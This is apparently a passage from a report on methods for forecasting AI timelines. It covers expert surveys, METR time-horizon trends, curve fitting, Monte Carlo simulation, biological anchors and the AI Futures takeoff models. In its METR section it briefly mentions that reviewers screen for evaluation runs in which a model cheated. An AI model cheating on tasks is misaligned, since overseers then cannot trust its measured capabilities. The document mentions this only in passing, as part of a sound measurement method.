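A forecaster can misjudge an abrupt rise in a benchmark score and still be roughly right about the date of HLMI, so errors in forecasting benchmarks don't directly show how wrong forecasts of AGI are. Researchers have compared experts' forecasts of energy technology costs with simple extrapolation, but most forecast dates for HLMI are too far ahead for such a comparison.

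### Jumps within an answer

A median date doesn't show whether a respondent expects progress to jump. Suppose a researcher in 2024 thinks HLMI needs many small advances and gives it a 10% chance by 2038, 50% by 2042 and 90% by 2046. A colleague thinks it needs a single insight, which could come at any time. If the colleague's median is also 2042, a constant arrival rate implies a 10% chance by 2027 and a 90% chance only by 2084. AI Impacts' three-part questions capture this difference, but a journalist who quotes only the year 2042 leaves it out.

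The combined forecast from 2023 is also wide, with a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Researchers who each predict steady progress, but at very different speeds, could produce the same curve, so its width does not show that respondents expect jumps.

Fitting a gamma curve can also remove a jump from an individual answer. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a breakthrough in the next few years, and otherwise no prospect of HLMI for half a century, would answer 30% for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. A gamma curve can't stay flat for 30 years, so it moves some of the probability into decades the respondent had ruled out.

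Asking directly about sudden change avoids this problem. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. 29% of respondents called the argument for an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

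The Cybernews poll suggests that some researchers expect a large step soon. About 66% said that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, while 52% said that it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents gave both answers.

### Evidence that only experts have

A researcher may know which experiments failed last month, which results went unpublished and how many colleagues are stuck on the same problem. A formal model can use such knowledge only after someone has turned it into a number. Any expert who gave a date in 2021 could consider the abilities of that year's AI systems, which Davidson's model left out.

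AI Impacts defends its survey partly by arguing that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is already assuming something about the future. AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. It also calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

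A modeller can ask experts for one input, such as the fraction of insights that the Median Group's model needs, and calculate the date separately. Grace and colleagues asked about progress that respondents had seen for themselves, and how much slower it would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. But so many people answered 0% or 100% that the researchers suspected some had misunderstood the question.

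## Extrapolating a trend to a threshold

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend chooses a measure of progress, fits a curve to its past values, sets the threshold that counts as the technology's arrival, and finds the date when the curve reaches it. Others can check these steps, which they cannot do when an expert gives a date in a survey.

If the measure doubles every $D$ days and stands at $x_0$ now, it will stand at $x_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$ after $t$ days. It reaches a threshold $X$ after

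$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{X}{x_0}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. If the threshold $X$ is set at half its correct value, the estimated date is one doubling time too early, whether the outcome is one year away or ten. An error in the doubling time $D$ shifts the date more the further away the outcome is, because a $D$ that is 10% too short makes the whole estimated wait 10% too short.

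The forecaster also has to decide whether to extrapolate from the latest model or from the fitted line. If the model is one doubling above the line, starting from the model gives a date one doubling time earlier. Starting from the line assumes that the model's lead is a fluke that will fade.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind in AI is the growth of the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, averaging about five years of experience, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

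An AI model then attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR fits a curve for the probability $p$ that the model completes a task of length $\ell$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln \ell)}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $p$ is one half when $\ell = h$. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, with a possible acceleration from 2024.

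A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length and isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From 12 hours to a month of work

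Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 340 days (January 2027) | 660 days (November 2027) |
| Four months | 460 days (May 2027) | 900 days (July 2028) |
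| 196 days | 750 days (February 2028) | 1,450 days (January 2030) |

The shortest and longest doubling times come from METR's January 2026 update, which fitted one line to models since 2024 and another to the whole series since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

These dates are arithmetic, not a forecast. The 89-day doubling time also predates March 2026, when METR fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 25%. Removing a 25% inflation from the end of a two-year trend line lowers the horizon there by 20%, or about a third of a doubling out of eight. That alone would lengthen the doubling time only to about 93 days.

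Errors in the human timings matter more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at a four-month doubling time. Counting failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, so they would reach a working month six to ten weeks earlier.

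ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change the doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary professional would need. Horizons would then have grown faster than the chart shows.

### Which years to fit

The top and bottom rows of the table differ only because they use different periods, and for the working year the gap is more than two years. Forecasters had the same problem before the 2026 update. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the whole record.

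GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and METR's January 2026 table lists its time horizon as 214 minutes on a newer and longer set of tasks. Extending that by six months gives a forecast for February 2026 of 6.5 hours if the horizon doubles every 210 days, or 9.1 hours at the more recent doubling time of 135 days. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, reached about 12 hours. The 135-day forecast was closer, but both were too low, and a single model is a weak test.

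A recent trend may also depend on spending growth that can't last. According to the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning without multiplying its whole budget only while that spending is a small share of the total.

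Another possible explanation for the faster growth is that some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

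Leading models crossed that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so a trend line that starts in 2024 includes part of the crossing. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose twelvefold in under a year, doubling about every 97 days. All of that growth was above 30 minutes, so the easy stretch seems to explain little of the recent pace.

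Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the wider objection that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Forecasting a date is possible without equal intervals if the trend stays straight in the chosen unit up to the threshold, but past data cannot guarantee that it will for task lengths nobody has yet tested.

### Half the time or four times in five

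A company that wants to hand over work without checking it cares about success rates far above 50%. METR's curve gives the length of task a model completes at any success rate $p$:

$$\ell_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. Its 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, it was four times the 80% horizon, which makes $\beta$ equal to 1. On the same curve, the model would complete tasks of an hour and three quarters 90% of the time, and tasks of about ten minutes 99%.

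With a four-month doubling time, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability should expect AI to reach any given threshold eight months later than a forecaster who accepts 50%. For 99% reliability, the delay is more than two years. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates.

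### Models that outgrow the tasks

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 70% of them. The horizon lies beyond the data, and its value depends on the assumed steepness of the curve, $\beta$. The horizon is 28 hours if $\beta$ is 1.5, 37 hours if it is 1, and 66 hours if it is 0.6. The difference between the lowest and highest estimates is equivalent to about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

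Some forecasters avoid the problem by predicting horizons from another measure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's index in a similar way to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates are themselves extrapolations, so they aren't evidence that the trend in horizons has continued.

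METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was released on 20 November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, writes that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, for instance, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

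### What a month-long task means

Reaching a horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks doesn't show that an AI can replace an employee, though a forecaster might choose that threshold because an AI that can do a month's work seems able to. METR's task times are for newcomers to a project, and an employee who already knows it could be much faster. The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear instructions and are marked automatically. In follow-up work, METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole.

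Naam compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed on 80% of real research tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment to the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. With a doubling time of four months, models would reach any given task length on real work about 20 months later than on the benchmark, even if they improved equally fast on both. Naam argues that they are improving more slowly on real work and that the gap is widening.

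OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) seems at first to be evidence against him. It reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for those needing four to eight.

Fitting METR's kind of curve to those two pairs of figures, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives the following rough horizons:

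| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

A curve fitted to two points per month is unreliable, and the 80% values lie far outside those points. Still, the calculation suggests that both accounts could be right, if agents at OpenAI became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. In that case, the 50% and 80% trends have separated in real work, although they move together on METR's tasks, and a forecaster can't get an 80% date by adding a fixed number of months to a 50% date.

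### Has the curve begun to level off?

The exponential formula assumes that growth continues at the same proportional rate until the threshold. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a levelling curve fits METR's data just as well. They took the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025 and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that at first resembles an exponential, then bends and approaches a ceiling. The bend, or inflection point, fell on 6 June 2025, before the end of the data period.

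Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against the observed horizons, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But this measure gives early models almost no weight. A 10% error on GPT-5 is 14 minutes, four times GPT-4's horizon. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to prove that progress is ending.

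Later models show that the simple sigmoid was wrong. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The horizon then was about two hours, between o3's 110 minutes in April and GPT-5's 137 minutes in August, so the ceiling would be about four hours. METR's newer tasks gave longer horizons for the same models, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion as GPT-5's horizon makes it a little over six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon twice that long by February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and Claude Mythos Preview's was longer still.

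Ge and colleagues also offer a model with two components, which is harder to dismiss:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the base model, and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the scale. Both $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids. According to this formula, $b$ passed its inflection point in November 2024, just as reasoning replaced it as the source of growth, and $r$ would pass its own in June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens.

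Results from the models of early 2026 therefore can't distinguish between the two projections, although Claude Opus 4.6 was above both. Results from the second half of the year can, and they show no levelling off. The record on Epoch's index rose by 4.5 points between June and September, which by Naam's rule of thumb is almost one doubling in under three months. This evidence is indirect, since the rule comes from earlier models, but METR's November update also found continued exponential gains.

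Ge and colleagues use a theorem to explain why technologies that each level off can together look exponential. They multiply $k$ sigmoids whose inflections come at regular intervals. While all of them are still rising steeply, the product grows as $e^{kx}$, where $x$ is time. Each time one levels off, the coefficient of $x$ falls by about one, and after the last inflection the product stays within a factor of four of its ceiling. Proportional growth can therefore only slow down if the set of technologies is fixed. It stays constant only if new technologies keep being added.

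The doubling time has shortened since 2024, which this simplified version rules out. The two-component model allows it, because a reasoning term that starts near zero can speed up total growth for a while. Anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving about as often as they have.

In response to suggestions that the curve is levelling off, METR says that nobody can estimate a sigmoid's ceiling from its left-hand side. The algebra supports this. A sigmoid that has reached a fraction $q$ of its ceiling is below its initial exponential by the same fraction. If the ceiling is 120 hours and the horizon is 12 hours, the shortfall is 10%, much smaller than the measurement uncertainty. METR therefore cannot rule out a ceiling of 120 hours from its data.

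A ceiling just above the threshold delays the outcome more than a much higher one does. With the same 167-hour threshold, a start at 12 hours and an early doubling time of four months, the wait is 15 months if there is no ceiling. It is 17 months with a ceiling of 500 hours and 25 months with a ceiling of 200 hours. With a ceiling of 150 hours, the horizon never reaches the threshold.

### Turning the line into probabilities

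A single date gives no idea of the likely error. Farmer and Lafond supply one with their random walk for the logarithm of cost, described in the section on duration. For a forecaster who has $m$ yearly changes to learn from and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the full formula is

$$E[\varepsilon^2] = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the forecast error divided by the estimated yearly standard deviation. The bracket is the earlier sum of future noise and error in the drift. The fraction at the front allows for not knowing the standard deviation either. It is 2 with five years of data and 1.07 with 33.

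To test this, Farmer and Lafond forecast past costs for their 53 technologies using only the data available before each forecast. When they rescaled the errors by the formula and allowed for surprises that persist from year to year, the errors for different technologies and periods followed roughly the same distribution. The test supports the width of the ranges but doesn't show that individual forecasts were close.

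The same method can turn the 167-hour example into probabilities. Suppose the horizon has grown by an average of three doublings a year over seven yearly changes, with a standard deviation of one doubling (an invented figure). The threshold is 3.8 doublings away, so the simple formula puts arrival after 15 months. The random walk gives a 24% chance that the horizon is above the threshold after one year and an 89% chance after two. If a forecaster fits only the recent, faster years, the slope is less certain. With only three yearly changes, the chances are 28% and 82%.

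Forecasters can also measure progress against effort instead of time. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, while the generalised form of Moore's law has it fall by a fixed percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two on past data. Their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the great majority of cases. If production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same forecast, so using production instead of time helps only when the growth rate of production changes.

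Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such models with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They checked earlier forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies against the actual costs. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which tended to be too narrow, and the models' medians were closer. But almost every forecast, by either method, underestimated progress, probably because public policy and growing markets had changed the conditions in which the industry worked.

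This is a reason to prefer a trend over a panel when the product is well defined and has a long record of costs. It is weaker support for using trends to forecast AI timelines, because the record goes back seven years and people disagree about which value of the measure would count as arrival.

### Jumps and changes of slope

A forecaster who sees an unusually high new value often can't tell whether the trend has jumped or become steeper. Suppose a horizon has doubled 0, 3, 6, 9 and 15 times since the first measurement in successive yearly readings, and the outcome arrives after 27 doublings. The outcome is four years away if the last year brought a one-off jump and growth returns to three doublings a year, but only two years away if growth stays at six.

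A straight line fitted to all five points reaches the threshold in 3.7 years. The random walk, which starts from the latest point and uses the average yearly change, reaches it in 3.2 years. Neither method is designed to identify what happened, but the forecaster will have a better idea a year later, when the horizon is about 18 or about 21.

With a four-month doubling time, a jump of one doubling brings every later threshold forward by four months. If the doubling time instead halves and stays there, the working-month threshold arrives almost eight months sooner and the working-year threshold about 15 months sooner.

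Estimates of a change in slope also depend on which models the forecaster includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model reported that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes unreleased models. Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3, progress that would have taken two years at the earlier pace would take between 8 and 18 months.

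## Simulating the path

There is rarely a formula for the arrival time when progress is expected to change speed along the way and occasionally jump. But one possible history is easy to calculate, so forecasters can use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer calculates thousands of histories and counts how many reach the outcome by each date.

### Three runs by hand

A basic simulation has four steps:

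1. Draw the distance to the outcome, the starting speed and the chance of jumps from probability distributions that express the forecaster's uncertainty.
2. Advance one year. Add that year's progress and any jump to the distance covered, then update the speed.
3. If the distance covered has reached the distance required, record the date and stop. Otherwise repeat step 2 until a cut-off date, and count a run that gets that far as "not yet arrived".
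4. Start again with new draws, several thousand times. The share of runs that arrive by a given year is the estimated probability of arrival by then.

Suppose three runs all draw a distance of 5 units and a speed of 1 unit a year. In the first, nothing unusual happens, and the journey takes five years. In the second, a jump of one unit in the second year leaves only four units of ordinary progress, so the journey takes four years. In the third, the speed halves after year three, so the remaining two units take four years, for a total of seven. The median of the three is five years and the mean is 5.3.

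A simple case with a known answer is a good test of the program. If each year ends with a 20% chance of a one-unit jump, the five units take three years in 10% of histories, four years in 49% and five years in 41%. If the program's results are far from these shares, it has a mistake.

With 10,000 runs, an estimated probability of 10% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. A million runs would cut that to 0.03, but would not correct the estimate if the forecaster had assumed the wrong speed.

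### Dates without a path

Each run of Sandberg's model of brain emulation draws dates for three requirements (computing power, scanning and neuroscience) and takes the latest, instead of simulating progress year by year. The computing date depends on the project's budget, which is also drawn at random, because a rich project can buy a big enough machine years before a poor one. According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gives emulation a 10% chance by 2047, 50% by 2064 and 88% by 2100.

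Sandberg fitted some of the distributions to historical data and based others on his own judgement. The result is very sensitive to some of those based on judgement. Epoch AI's staff gave the model a weight of only 3% in their comparison. They considered brain emulation largely unrelated to current AI progress, and the model's projections of computing power had not come true.

The model fixes all dates at the start of each run, so better scanning cannot speed up neuroscience during the run. Including such effects requires simulating the path step by step.

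### Biological anchors

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and asked when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec forecast 2010, which he later changed to 2040. Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999, and Legg has given even odds by 2028 since 2001. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up surprisingly well compared with what most people expected at the time.

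In 2020, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on several "biological anchors". They ranged from as low as $10^{24}$ operations, based on the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime, to as high as $10^{52}$, based on the computation performed by evolution. Other anchors started from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome and added an assumption about how much processing a model must do at each step of its training. Cotra weighted the anchors to get a single probability distribution.

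To turn a draw from that distribution into a date, the model finds the first year $t$ in which

$$S(t)\,P(t)\,A(t) \ge R$$

Here $R$ is the computation required with today's algorithms, $S$ the dollars a developer will spend on a training run, $P$ the operations a dollar buys and $A$ the gain from better algorithms. The left-hand side is effective compute.

For example, suppose developers can manage $10^{26}$ today and a simulation run draws a requirement of $10^{32}$. Suppose also that each year spending doubles, hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute for the money and algorithms become three times as efficient (all invented rates). Effective compute then grows 8.4-fold a year and reaches the requirement in 6.5 years, or in 8.7 years if budgets stop growing after two. At the full rate, the dates for the lowest and highest anchors would be about 30 years apart, so most of the spread in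 dates comes from not knowing $R$.

Epoch AI gives the results as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Two years after the report, Cotra's own median was 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI and become more confident that larger versions of existing methods would be enough.

The inputs have since moved in the same direction. Davidson's takeoff model, a successor that took its compute requirement from the biological anchors, gave a median of 2040 with his original settings. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than expected since then, and updating the model with the actual growth moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Forecasters can correct $S$, $P$ and $A$ as data arrive, but they cannot check $R$ until somebody builds the system. The AI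 Futures Project now thinks benchmark results are better evidence about $R$ than comparisons with the brain.

### When AI changes its own speed

Unlike Cotra's model, Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE make the rate at which algorithms improve depend on how capable AI has become. Both divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and assume that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. At each step, the model calculates what share of tasks AI can do and how much research that makes possible, given the compute available for experiments and for running the AI. The research equation then gives the resulting gain in software efficiency, which raises effective compute for the next step.

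A key input is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. Suppose the gap is four factors of ten, and that human researchers alone would need a year for each. If AI did its share of the work instantly, and that share rose evenly from 20% to 100%, the researchers would have an average of 40% of the work left. Crossing the gap would take 1.6 years instead of four. With a gap of eight factors of ten, it would take 3.2 years.

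This toy version exaggerates the speed-up near the end, when people have almost nothing left to do and progress becomes almost instantaneous. In the real models, researchers still need compute for their experiments, which slows them down however much labour AI provides. With median settings, AGI arrives in 2034 in GATE.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding at an AI company and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

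A set of simulations accompanied the story. Their target was a "superhuman coder", which could replace a company's programmers with thirty copies of each, all as good as the best of them and working thirty times as fast. The simpler of two methods started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that took 4.5 months to double. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to steady doubling and about the same to an accelerating curve, on which each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. The total time for infinitely many such doublings is finite:

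$$T_0 + 0.9\,T_0 + 0.81\,T_0 + \dots = \frac{T_0}{1-0.9} = 10\,T_0$$

With $T_0$ at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. More generally, if each doubling is a fraction $\alpha$ shorter than the last, the horizon after time $t$ is

$$h(t) = h_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent is negative, so $h$ goes to infinity as $t$ approaches $T_0/\alpha$. The starting horizon $h_0$ does not affect that date.

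The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, took the model apart in mid-2025 and made this property a central objection. The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. One said six weeks of work, while Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said ten years. On the accelerating curve, that disagreement is worth less than eight months:

| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Doublings | Time with steady doublings | Time if each is 10% shorter |
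|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 working years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 working months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

The last row shows a test a Reddit user ran on the published code. An AI that could do only 15-nanosecond tasks would be useless, yet on this curve it is just 15 months behind one that can do 15-minute tasks. In the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

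The 10% therefore matters far more than the state of AI in 2025, but the original code included no uncertainty about it. The arguments for it were weak. One was that a person who can do a week-long task needs few extra skills for a year-long one. Titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which have many more examples of short tasks to learn from.

The code also sped up every curve, including the "exponential" one, to account for AI's help with research. When titotal ran this part of the code backwards, the result implied that AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

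The other method, which the forecasters preferred, began by estimating when AI would match the best people on a set of machine-learning tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses for the date, which differed considerably from the fitted curve. Lifland said the curve had informed the guesses.

Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data, which then covered 11 models. The curves fit almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With so few data points, the choice of curve must depend on arguments about how AI progress works, and titotal thought the simulations made those arguments look more settled than they were.

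Lifland accepted part of the criticism. He withdrew one argument for acceleration, treated the 10% as uncertain and released a version whose dates were about two years later. He agreed that the accelerating curve was crude, and said he would have thought rapid acceleration much less likely if horizons had still been tiny. But he defended using intuition. No data exist for several important parameters, and he argued that publishing the guesses at least lets others inspect and change them.

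The AI Futures Project also gives a general argument for acceleration. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon will then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it does not show that the bend has begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last.

### The AI Futures Model

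The December 2025 model replaced both methods. It starts from forecasts of a leading company's compute and human workforce, and simulates how AI adds to the work of programmers and researchers. More research produces better software, with diminishing returns, and better software raises effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI gets better at two separate skills. One is coding, which lets the company run experiments faster. The other is "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them.

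The model records when AI reaches these milestones:

| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all of an AI company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher's taste as well, making all the company's researchers obsolete |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

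The simulation uses METR's time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute would fully automate coding, so the horizon has no direct effect on later stages. To make this estimate, the forecaster guesses what 80% horizon an automated coder would need and how the horizon will grow with effective compute. The simulation then works out when a company will reach that level of compute, so a chip shortage delays the date and automated research brings it forward.

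From then on, research taste matters most, since extra coding helps less and less when compute for experiments is scarce. In the group's model, improvements in taste alone can make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last if taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. With median settings it doesn't, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so if the first took a year, the next two would take about 14 and 17 months. But the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they accelerate at least as much as in the AI 2027 model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Growth in compute can still produce a fast takeoff when improvements in taste alone would not.

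With Lifland's settings, the median date for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for a shortage of training data. His 80% range was 2027 to 2085. The model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, which he raised to 30%.

For the superhuman coder, the old method with median settings and accelerating horizons had given January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. The group traces the five-year difference to four changes:

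| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |
| New estimates of other parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

The two-year delay in the top row has two causes. The old model left out diminishing returns, implicitly assuming that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. It also assumed that AI would add more to research between 2025 and the superhuman coder than the new model does. About half of that difference came from a bug, and the rest from a more optimistic method of interpolation. So most of the shift came from the group's corrections, and much less from new evidence about AI.

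The shape of the horizon curve still mattered. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating curve with an exponential one delayed the projected arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential curve with the faster doubling time of about four months gave 2030. Titotal responded to the new model by asking for a test against actual data, because METR's plain exponential had held up well in the months after AI 2027 appeared and the accelerating curve had not.

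### A year of revisions

By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

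In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to depend less on the time horizon. They conceded that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift is $u$ now, an automated coder corresponds to uplift $U$, and $u-1$ doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

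$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. A survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered its estimate too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time would move the date to 2030. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, would delay the date by only three or four months.

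A third version estimated when AI companies' revenue would reach the level that an automated coder implies. So far, revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three versions gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three versions. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the parameters.

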